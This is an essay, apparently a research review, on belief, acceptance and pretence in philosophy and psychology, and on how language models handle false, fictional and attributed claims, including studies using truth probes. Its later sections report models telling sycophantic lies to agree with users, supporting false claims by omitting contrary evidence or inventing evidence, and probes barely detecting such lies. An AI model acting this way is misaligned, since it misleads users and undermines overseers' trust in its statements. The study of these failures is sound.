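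Nathan Salmon answers that both men are thinking about a mythical witch, an abstract thing created by a mistaken theory, much as Conan Doyle created a character on Kripke's view. The de re reading is then true. Braun objects that the original sentence contains "witch", not "mythical witch". Salmon replies that "witch" is ambiguous, and accepts that "There are witches" is therefore true on one reading.

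Alward has a better objection. In a country full of real witches where the newspaper had nevertheless invented Meg, the report about Hob and Nob could still be true, and it would be just as puzzling. So the puzzle is how two people can share a focus when there is nothing at it, and supplying an abstract object changes the case instead of explaining it. Sandgren (2018), in *Which witch is which?*, likewise argues that such exotic objects do not explain how two astronomers' beliefs about Vulcan had a common focus. Alward's own solution is that people can refer to Meg although she is not real in any way, which many readers will find no easier to accept than the mythical witch.

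Hob and Nob plainly do share a newspaper. Braun suggests that a common source like this may be enough, which fits Kripke's point that a name's history matters more than any description. Someone who follows the village gossip therefore has to group Hob's belief with Nob's question under "Meg" and remember which man thinks what, without counting Meg among the inhabitants.

### Taking something as true for a purpose

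People can also suppose or imagine something themselves without believing it. A mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction. Imagining usually goes further than supposing by adding details that do not follow from anything, such as the colour of a witch's shawl. Neither has to continue after the exercise ends.

Philosophers use "acceptance" for something more durable. Robert Stalnaker used the word broadly in a 1984 book, where accepting a claim means treating it as true for some purpose and ignoring, for the time being, the possibility that it is false. Belief is one way of accepting a claim, and going along with it for the sake of a conversation is another. For example, a dinner guest who knows that the host's Ming vase is a copy may still call it "the Ming vase" all evening.

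In a 1992 book, L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance, treating neither as a kind of the other. He took belief to be a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance to be a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can adopt such a policy at will, but they cannot decide to feel that something is true. For the length of a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while feeling sure that he is guilty.

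Bas van Fraassen applied a similar distinction to science in 1980. On his view, a scientist who accepts a theory commits to working with it, but need only believe that it is right about everything observable. A chemist in 1770 could have accepted phlogiston theory in this sense by trusting its predictions about candles and mice in sealed jars and using it to plan his experiments, without having an opinion on whether phlogiston existed.

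Acceptance makes it harder to infer beliefs from behaviour. The lawyer reasons from her client's innocence and acts on it, so an observer who saw her only in court would conclude that she believed in it. The difference between accepting his innocence and believing in it appears outside court, for instance when she decides whether to leave him alone with her belongings. Consistent conduct within one setting is therefore weak evidence of belief, which is why the working sense of belief adopted earlier spans contexts.

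### How a banana can be a telephone

Psychologists met the same problem in small children, who begin to pretend between about eighteen months and two years. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked how a child can treat a banana as a telephone without ruining her idea of a telephone. If she pretended by connecting her mental symbol for telephones to the banana, as she does to real telephones, the symbol would come to mean both telephones and bananas. The more she did this, the more she would see a banana as a kind of telephone, and the less she would be able to pretend that it was one. Leslie called this problem representational abuse.

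Leslie's solution was a kind of mental quotation mark. At a pretend tea party, a child sees that a cup is empty. She copies this representation and puts the copy in quotation marks, which suspend its normal connections to the world, while the original keeps them. He called this decoupling. She can now change the copy to "this empty cup contains tea" without changing what she thinks cups are. Finally, she attaches the copy to somebody, forming a representation such as *I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea"*, with *Mother* in place of *I* when her mother is pretending.

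The child still applies her ordinary knowledge inside the quotation marks. She knows that liquid pours out of an upturned cup and wets what it lands on, so if she upturns the cup, she can infer that the table is wet. Under Leslie's rule, whatever follows from a quoted claim is also quoted, so the table is wet only in the pretence and she doesn't expect her sleeve to get damp.

Leslie noticed that the kinds of pretence match the logical peculiarities of belief reports. Letting a banana stand in for a telephone corresponds to Quine's opacity. Pretending that a doll's clean face is dirty corresponds to the way "John believes the cat is white" leaves the cat's real colour open. Inventing a spoon corresponds to the way a belief report need not imply that what it is about exists. He concluded that pretence and belief reports rest on the same form of mental representation.

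Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, instead give pretence its own compartment, the Possible World Box, alongside a Belief Box and a Desire Box. A "box" here is a group of mental states with similar causes and effects. They need not share a place in the brain. When a game begins, its premise goes into the Possible World Box, together with the contents of the Belief Box. An updating process then removes whatever conflicts with the premise, as it would revise a person's beliefs after startling news. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows how minds do this so quickly. The inference mechanism used for ordinary beliefs works out what else would be true, and another process makes up details that can't be inferred, such as who is on the telephone.

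Pretence is orderly because it shares inference processes with belief. In one of Leslie's later experiments, a child and an experimenter pretended to fill two toy cups, and the experimenter turned one upside down. When asked for the empty cup, two-year-olds pointed to the overturned one, although both had been empty all along. Nichols and Stich filmed college students pretending, including one playing a cashier who correctly gave $15.15 in change from a pretend twenty-dollar bill for a $4.85 order.

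The boxes differ in how they affect action, because the contents of the Possible World Box don't cause action directly. On this theory, a person who pretends has a real desire to behave roughly as she would if the premise were true, and a real belief about what that behaviour would be. Both are ordinary mental states, and they compete with her other ones. One of the students, pretending that she had heard a burglar in the basement, dialled the emergency number but took precautions so that the call didn't go through. If she had believed there was a burglar, she would have wanted the call to go through.

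Some effects of supposing something get past the barrier. In a recorded conversation that Nichols and Stich reproduce, a four-year-old called Abe refuses to pretend that a monster is coming, saying "it's too scary". They suspect that emotions respond to what people suppose as well as to what they believe. So a strong emotional reaction to an idea is poor evidence that someone believes it.

Leslie and his critics disagree most about whether a child who joins in when her mother pretends a banana is a telephone must understand that her mother is in the mental state of pretending. Nichols and Stich think the child need only see that her mother is behaving in a way that would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone. Friedman and Leslie (2007) replied that a child who used this test would mistake much ordinary behaviour for pretence and miss many real cases of it. In *The pretense debate*,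 Stich and Tarzia (2015) conceded that the original account could not explain children's early recognition of pretence, and offered a revised account in which children still do not need the concept of a mental state.

### Whether people believe what they understand

Both theories of pretence assume that a person can have a claim in mind without believing it. So did Descartes, who held that we first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared the two views to ways of running a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red label on every work of fiction and a blue one on every work of nonfiction, so an unlabelled book is one that nobody has read yet. A Spinozan librarian labels only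 the fiction, which takes less work but means that a new novel looks like nonfiction until somebody labels it.

The librarians give the same answers when they finish their work, so Gilbert and colleagues tried interrupting them. They told 35 students they were learning Hopi words and showed them statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", but the words were nonsense. After most statements, the screen showed "true" or "false". On some of these trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, students labelled each statement "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

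Interruption made little difference to how often students identified true statements correctly (55% without it, 58% with it). But it reduced the figure for false statements from 55% to 35%, and raised the share of them that students called true from 21% to 33%. The interrupted students hadn't forgotten the statements, since they mistook only 9% of them for ones they had never seen, compared with 8% without interruption.

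Another experiment tested whether people can avoid believing something false by expecting it to be false. Women watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the happiness was genuine. Interruption reduced correct identification of false smiles from 65% to 35% but had little effect on identification of genuine ones. Learning beforehand that a smile was false made no detectable difference.

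In the last experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then speed-read some new statements about it and judged the same statements about ten seconds later, all without interruption. Only reading a false statement beforehand lowered the rate at which they correctly rejected it from 83.1% to 75.5%. Judging it beforehand raised the rate, which counts against familiarity alone as the explanation.

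The results fit Spinoza better than Descartes, but they are weak evidence for a claim about all understanding. In the Hopi experiment, each student was given only two interrupted false statements, and the rise in false statements called true narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Correct answers fell by twenty percentage points, but eight of those points went to "no information" or "never seen", as one would expect if interruption had left some claims unjudged. The finding that advance warning doesn't help is based on only eighteen women, with one interrupted false smile of each kind per woman.

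The materials also matter, since nobody has any prior reason to doubt that a twyrin is a doctor. In a conference poster, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but more often mistook true ones for false when they were implausible. This should not happen if people always began by accepting an idea. People who have forgotten whether a statement was true or false appear instead to judge by what seems likely.

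*Belief*, a recent paper defending the Spinozan view, cites evidence that people later use information they took in while mentally busy as a premise in their inferences, so the effect goes beyond slips on a memory test. But people also use what they accept, in Cohen's sense, as a premise, so this evidence would be stronger if it extended to choices with something at stake.

The students in the glark experiment knew that glarks were imaginary. A "true" statement was one that matched what the experimenters had taught them, so a student who wrongly agreed that glarks have brown fur had made a mistake about the fiction, and had not come to believe that glarks exist. A mind might well accept new claims about a topic by default while still keeping track of whether the topic is real.

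### One store with tags, or several stores

Leslie's quotation marks and the Possible World Box suggest two designs for a system that handles other people's beliefs. In the first, a single store holds every claim, and each claim is tagged with the person or story it belongs to, such as Priestley, the Holmes stories or the thinker herself. Lewis's story operator works like such a tag. In the second, each person or supposed world has its own store, with its own copy of what is true there. This is closer to the self-contained games that Walton described.

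We can test whether a system puts pretended claims in quotation marks or in a separate box, because the two designs differ in how many copies of a claim there are and in what happens when something breaks. Stich and Tarzia call the first design a "notational variant" of the second, and they are right if the marks only route a claim to different processes.

The historian and Priestley both believe that a candle goes out in a sealed jar. If she has one store, it holds this claim once, tagged both as her belief and as his. An experimenter who could alter the claim would then change both what she believes about the candle and her account of what Priestley expected. If she has separate stores, the experimenter could alter her record of Priestley's belief without changing her own.

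Tags and separate stores would also fail in different ways. If a claim loses its tag, it stays in memory but is attributed to the wrong person, so the historian might explain a house fire by phlogiston. If she loses the store of Priestley's beliefs, she can no longer work out what he would say, but her own chemistry is unharmed. Gilbert's interrupted students look more like people who had lost tags, since they remembered the statements but got wrong whether they were true or false. However, tags for who believes a claim might be harder to lose than tags for whether it is true.

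Another way to test whether the historian uses one store or two is to check when new information becomes available. Suppose that while reasoning as Priestley, she learns something about mice that conflicts with nothing he believed. If there is one store, she can use the fact in that reasoning immediately. If she copied her beliefs into a second store at the start, she can't use it there until she updates the copy. Nichols and Stich treat consulting the Belief Box and copying its contents as equivalent, which is nearly true for a short game.

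The case of Hob and Nob favours the single store, which can keep one file on Meg, with the claim about the mare tagged as Hob's and the question about the sow tagged as Nob's. If each man has his own store, something else has to link the two files on her. A system with separate stores should seldom confuse Hob's opinions with Nob's, but should be worse at detecting that they are thinking about the same witch. A single store with tags should produce the opposite pattern of errors.

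In a language model, researchers can attempt some of these interventions directly, by changing activations that seem to carry a claim or its owner. If a probe trained on claims a text presents as fact also works on claims the text attributes to Priestley, that would not decide between the two designs. Nichols and Stich suspect that the contents of their two boxes are in the same code, and if they are right, the probe could succeed on both designs. Researchers would learn more by changing the owner and checking whether the claim stays the same, or by changing one owner's copy of the claim and checking whether the other's changes too.

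## What models say about fictional, false and attributed claims

A historian who can report that Priestley believed in phlogiston should be just as able to report that the student in front of her does. Many language models are much better at the first kind of report than the second.

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions made by putting 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 formats. In one format, the user states a belief, such as "I believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis", and then asks, "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis?" The options are yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. The models chose it 92.1% of the time when the statement was true but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the false belief belonged to somebody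 called James or Mary, they were right 80.7% of the time.

Newer models have almost stopped making the mistake about James and Mary, but still make it about the user. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the journal version of the study, gives averages for 24 models and counts those from GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards as newer:

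| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| True statements judged correctly | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| False statements judged correctly | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging the user's belief when it is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in acknowledging a third person's belief when it is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

James Zou, who led the study, says that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had the same trouble. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), he gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes people use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth.

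Newer models can probably represent a false belief without endorsing it, since the bottom row of the table shows that they do so for Mary. The question about the user is also strange, because people rarely ask what they themselves believe just after saying it. A cooperative listener may therefore assume that they want to know whether they are right.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this explanation on ten open models by replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", the models did 28 percentage points worse on false statements than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and reversed with "seriously doubt", where they did 14 points worse on the true statements. A model that is really answering whether the statement is true would produce this reversal, because it would confirm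 doubts about falsehoods and reject doubts about facts. (Part of the gap for "vaguely remember" may even be good English, since many speakers would say that nobody can remember something that never happened.)

The models' written reasoning fits this too. In about 43% of the samples, the model checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, 25.1% of these samples reached the right answer, compared with 75.8% of the rest. When Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to check facts, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling the models to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the statement while answering, which clearly helped only one of the ten models.

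So most of KaBLE's result comes from how models interpret the question. But the instruction did not raise accuracy to 100%, and Nguyen and Salim did not test any of the leading closed models.

### Characters who are wrong

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to check whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false belief says that Sally will look in the basket. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that three reasoning models, including GPT-5, made almost no errors on this test or on a version about what one character thinks another believes. They made none on short stories about lies, jokes and pretend play. But on a story about a double bluff in a game of hide-and-seek, all three considered the right explanation and then chose a wrong one.

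Finetuning seems to affect whether models can separate a character's false belief from the truth. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test in which one character has a false belief about a colour and a second knows the true colour. The model must say what the second character thinks the first believes. Both colours appear in the text in random order, so copying the latest one doesn't work. Pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters failed and gave the true colour. Models finetuned to follow instructions passed if they had about 7 billion parameters or more, and the leading models made no errors. The pretrained models may still compute the right answer but not output it when they continue a text.

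Researchers dispute how much such results prove. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier models often failed when the stories were changed slightly, and that researchers disagree about whether the test measures the same thing in a model as in a child. More importantly for this question, Sally is wrong about where a marble is, but the marble exists. A model could pass every one of these tests by keeping track of who believes what, and still have no settled view on whether phlogiston is real.

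### What a speaker is committed to

Both halves of "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, yet the sentence is absurd to assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half takes back what the first half conveyed. The absurdity goes away if the speaker isn't asserting the first half. For example, a historian reading aloud from Priestley can sensibly say "Breathing loads the air with phlogiston, but I don't believe that."

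Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, all open except Claude Haiku 5.5, on 200 Moorean sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They asked whether each sentence made sense when said by a woman called Robin. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones ("but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("but it isn't"), as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. When Robin was reading the first half from a school worksheet, acceptance of the Moorean sentences rose by 53 percentage points in models that reasoned before answering and by 40 in models that didn't. It rose by at most 15 points for ordinary sentences, and by at most 10 for a Moorean sentence that wasn't on the worksheet.

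So the models do distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it. Zheng and colleagues then asked whether they work this out by thinking about the speaker. If they do, their judgements should obey a simple rule:

L(s | M) ∝ P(s) × S(M | s)

Here M is the Moorean sentence and s is a situation Robin might be in, including her evidence and beliefs. S(M | s) is the probability that she would say M in that situation, P(s) is how likely the situation was to begin with, and L(s | M) is how likely a listener should consider it after hearing her say M. If Robin would never say M in some situation, S(M | s) is zero, and a listener who hears M should rule that situation out.

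The models broke this rule. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what she would say, most models answered that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". When asked separately who might say that sentence, many of the same models picked someone in exactly her position. With reasoning turned on, models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family.

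The models' written reasoning suggests why. When the sentence came without context, the models rejected it in 70% of samples by citing a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and the Qwen models and Haiku usually named Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences instead of deriving it from what assertion requires of a speaker. That is plausible, although a philosophy student who remembered the paradox from a lecture might answer the same way, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The experiment also concerns what Robin is committed to, so a model could get every answer right and still assert things it doesn't believe.

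### Supposing that London is the capital of France

A user can put a false claim to a model without asserting it, for example by supposing it or attributing it to somebody else. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers in 3,462 facts with wrong ones and phrased each resulting claim in 19 ways. They tested open models with 1 to 30 billion weights, each on facts it already knew. For example, after reading that London is the capital of France, a model had to say whether London is the capital and, separately, whether Paris is. It counted as following the user only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. The score was the number of cases in which the model followed the user, divided by the number in which it consistently followed either the user or its own knowledge.

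Averaged over 16 models, belief reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive phrasings, along with tentative claims, questions and counterfactuals such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." The most persuasive included commands to remember the claim, appeals to authority, and sentences addressed to a small child. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the user less than smaller ones did.

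The weak effect of belief reports is what we would expect from a system that can process a report of a belief without adopting the belief. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was more persuasive than average, even though a counterfactual, like a belief report, does not assert the claim it contains, and normally suggests that the claim is false. This is hard to call a mistake, because someone who has just agreed to suppose that London is the capital should say yes when asked whether it is, at least until the exercise ends. The best reply would be that London is the capital under the supposition and Paris is the capital in fact. Du and colleagues discarded every answer other than yes or no, so a model could not get credit for that reply.

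These questions also require a model only to repeat or reject the false claim. Leslie's children did more when they upturned a pretend cup of tea and worked out that the table was wet. Writing a story is closer to what the children did. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, gave four models 20 statements from conspiracy theories and fiction, and asked for a short story in which each was true. The models usually complied, but narrowly. In the stories based on fiction, everyone thinks that unicorns, for example, don't exist until somebody finds one in the jungle. None was set in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary. One model sometimes presented the statement only as a character's belief, without settling whether it was true.

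Khatun and Brown take the sameness of the stories as evidence that the models lack a stable picture of the world to alter. The sameness could equally show that the models have such a picture and depart from it as little as the request allows, much as Lewis's worlds stay close to ours. The models date from 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well current ones would write.

### Questions that take something for granted

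Someone who asks why phlogiston is lighter than air assumes that phlogiston exists. A good answer has to correct that assumption.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of insistence. The mildest requests asked about the claim, stronger requests took its truth for granted, and the most insistent demanded an article supporting it, with citations. Reasoning made models 2 to 11% more accurate overall, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. At the most insistent level, models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims.

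The average includes the neutral questions, which don't presuppose the claim, so some of these failures must be ordinary ignorance. Failures on the most insistent prompts are harder to interpret, because a model asked for an article in favour of a claim may only be making a case for it, like a defence lawyer who thinks her client is guilty. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two open models had supported false claims, along with the models' reasoning. In 43% of cases, the reasoning showed the model choosing favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. About 12% of the failures involved invented evidence. A model that deliberately leaves out contrary evidence has not simply been taken in by the claim.

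Presuppositions are subtler in conditional sentences. "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" may mean only that Jack has a wetsuit if he dives. "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit" seems to presuppose that Sara has one, because liking coffee has nothing to do with wetsuits. Using 90 such sentences, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked 120 people and four models to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable, and to rate from 0 to 7 how likely the thing mentioned was to exist.

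People gave lower ratings when the two halves of a sentence were unrelated, especially if the item mentioned was one few people own. GPT-5 rated Jack's wetsuit and Sara's the same, at 6, and its ratings across all the sentences had no significant correlation with people's. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, matched people best, but its correlation was only 0.25, or 0.38 when each sentence came with a line of background. A separate model then graded the written reasoning against a checklist based on linguistic theory, and the order reversed. GPT-5 met 63% of the criteria with the background line, while Qwen met 39%, the lowest score of the four models.

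Azin and colleagues suggest that Qwen may be matching surface patterns and that GPT-5 reacts to the word "her" without considering whether coffee is relevant. But GPT-5's rating for Sara is easy to defend. If an honest and reliable speaker refers to Sara's wetsuit, she probably has one, even if the sentence is odd. The people in the study seem to have judged whether she has one from how common wetsuits are, while GPT-5 accepted what the speaker took for granted. The instructions allowed either approach.

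### Concepts that nobody has heard of

Language models are trained on a lot of text about phlogiston, including text that says it doesn't exist. They have no such text to draw on for newly invented concepts. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models make up concepts in 17 college subjects and write multiple-choice questions about them as if they were real. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith. Other models then answered the questions without any further information.

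The models agreed with the question's author 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the author had first written a textbook paragraph about its concept, agreement rose to 86%, even though the model answering never saw the paragraph. Three of the researchers tried some of the questions and did far worse. The correct option was often the longest, but this explained only part of the models' success. Models apparently learn similar ideas of what a plausible theory would say, which is a kind of skill at modelling a concept that nobody uses.

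When asked whether one of the textbook paragraphs described a real concept, the models often correctly said no. Yet they seldom chose an extra option saying that the question had no answer because the concept didn't exist. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can recognise invented concepts but often fail to apply that knowledge. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models judged whole paragraphs in one case and short questions in the other. The original instructions also asked for only a letter, which encourages a model to answer as if the concept were real. Even so, Claude 3 Opus refused more than half of the questions that had no supporting paragraph.

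These were models from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since improved the test materials. *PhantomBench* (2026) combines words and parts of words from real concepts into plausible new names, then discards any that appear in a web-scale collection of text. This makes it much more likely that the names are absent from a model's training data. The benchmark tests whether models decline to answer, which is the right response to an unfamiliar name. But a model can decline without believing that the name refers to nothing, just as a chemist who has never heard of a mineral will decline to describe it without assuming it is imaginary.

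### One answer with several possible causes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much phlogiston charcoal contains, and it replies that charcoal is almost pure phlogiston. The chatbot may believe this, or it may be avoiding an argument with a user who seems to believe in phlogiston, or playing along with what looks like a game. It may also have taken the question to be about phlogiston theory, in which case its answer is correct.

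Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing the question. They can reverse the user's opinion to test for politeness. Khatun and Brown did this with 885 statements and nine models, presenting each statement once as something the user believed and once as something the user thought false. GPT-3 tended to agree both times, telling one user that affirmative action was necessary and another that it was not. GPT-4 usually kept to the same view, but took longer to state it when it disagreed with the user. Researchers can test how a model interprets the question by adding "in the real world", as Khatun and Brown also did, or by forbidding fact-checking, as Nguyen and Salim did. Playing along is harder to rule out, because a model may treat the follow-up question as part of the game.

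The tests described above mostly collect statements, ratings and essays. They rarely require a model to make a bet or a practical decision, which would help more. For example, a model could discuss the chemistry of 1770 for an hour and then be asked to choose a fire extinguisher for a burning store of charcoal.

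## What truth probes read in fictional and invented content

A chatbot's answer alone seldom shows whether the chatbot is mistaken, being polite or playing along. Researchers have therefore looked in its activations for its view of a statement, usually with a truth probe, which they train on true and false statements, mostly about plain facts. Fiction is a good test of what the probe has learned to detect, because "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's story but false in the actual world.

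### How to build a truth probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built probes for three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used short, uncontroversial statements about which city is in which country, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger.

To find which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt ending with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations pushed the model towards answering "TRUE" when swapped: those at the city's name, those at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and those at the end of the sentence about the city, including its full stop. Marks and Tegmark thought the last group might store whether the whole statement is true,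 so they built their probes from it.

The simplest kind of probe uses a difference of means. If μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation for a new statement minus the dataset's average activation. The product θ·x is large and positive if x lies towards the true statements, and σ turns this product into a number between 0 and 1.

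Logistic regression has almost the same form, p(x) = σ(w·x + b), but it finds w and b by adjusting them until the right labels get the highest probability, with the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining. The resulting direction can be misleading if the statements also vary in some other respect, such as topic, and the model encodes topic along a direction that is not perpendicular to truth. Logistic regression will then tilt w away from the topic direction to reduce interference. The probe sorts the statements well, but w no longer points along the direction that the model uses for truth.

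In the two larger models, the probes worked well on new subjects. Those trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses what the probe detects. They showed it a false statement about a Spanish word, added θ to the activations at the end of the sentence, and measured how far its answer moved towards "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 with a difference-of-means direction taken from sentences about cities and their negations. Subtracting θ from the activations for true statements, to move the answer towards "FALSE", scored 0.97. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52 on these two tests, although it classified statements about equally well.

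### A probe that cannot see the difference

Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions. The first records whether a statement holds in its frame (the world or story it is about). The second records whether that frame is the actual world. Each is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The last two columns give θ·x for two probes.

| Statement | Holds in its frame | Frame is the actual world | Probe trained on facts | Probe trained on frames |
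|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Paris is in Poland | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Peter Pan cannot fly | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

A researcher who trains a difference-of-means probe on plain facts starts with true statements at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, 1), so θ = (2, 0). The second entry is zero because all the training statements were about the actual world. For Frodo, at (1, −1), the probe gives 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. Paris in France gets exactly the same score. (Subtracting the average of the training data, (0, 1), changes nothing, since θ ignores the second dimension.)

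The second dimension still encodes that Frodo's journey is fictional. If the researcher instead subtracts the average for statements about fiction, (0, −1), from the average for statements about the actual world, (0, 1), the resulting probe, θ = (0, 2), separates Frodo from Paris perfectly. But the probe trained on facts would give the same scores if the model had no second dimension, so when it scores the sentence about Frodo as true, we can't conclude that the model takes Frodo to be real.

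Language models seem to have information about whether an entity is real, at least when asked. In a test reported in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model had to complete the prompt "Is it real or fictional?" It assigned an average probability of being real of 0.994 to real entities and 0.002 to known fictional ones.

### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether truth probes carry over to fiction. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional. For a fifth kind, ethical truth, they adapted 4,000 judgements from an existing dataset. Half the fictional statements were right about their story ("Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers") and half were wrong (the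 same sentence with "Tony Stark"). They presented every statement except the ethical judgements as an assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact."

AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes scored AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, and those trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others.

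This rules out the simplest account of a probe trained on facts, which is that it detects only literal truth about the actual world. Neither Steve Rogers nor Tony Stark is the real name of an actual Captain America, so such a probe would have no basis for ranking one sentence above the other. The probe must respond to something that also differs between truths and falsehoods within a story.

The direction may encode whether a statement is true within its frame, as in the toy example. Or the model may interpret the sentence as if it began with "in the comics", as Lewis thought readers often do. "In the comics, Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" is true of the actual world, so even a probe for actual truth should label the sentence true if the model interprets it that way. The request for a fact encourages this interpretation, because anyone who sensibly offers the name as a fact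 must mean a fact about the comics. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the sentence in a context that rules out this interpretation, such as an official register of births.

The result also doesn't show whether a probe rates fictional truths as highly as real ones, because the AUROC for fiction compares fictional statements only with each other. Suppose that being about fiction lowered a statement's score on the facts probe in the table by 3. Frodo's score would fall from 2 to −1 and Peter Pan's from −2 to −5. The probe would still rank the fictional statements perfectly, but it would now give Frodo's journey a probability of 0.27 and count it as false. This could easily happen in a real model, because the two directions need not be perpendicular.

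Researchers could learn more from sentences such as "Conan Doyle created Holmes", which are true of the actual world but contain a fictional name. A probe for fiction should respond to these sentences if the model marks the name as unreal, but not if the model marks only claims made within the stories.

### Where the probes fail

The same probes were barely better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed to be an expert and named a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer, and paired each lie with a case where the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

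The model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair. If a probe detects whether a statement fits what the current conversation treats as true, it should give both halves similar scores, and the scores were roughly similar. Ying and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding about fiction.

It fits another of their tests less well. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Only a false statement did what the user asked, so they counted the true statements as lies. A probe for literal truth should score close to 0, and a probe for what suits the pretence close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which suggests that they detect a mixture of the two or something else entirely.

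A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. So some direction separates honest from dishonest statements across all the datasets, even though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have a spectrum of truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain.

To study how these directions are related, they compared pairs of probes with a weighted version of cosine similarity:

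cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

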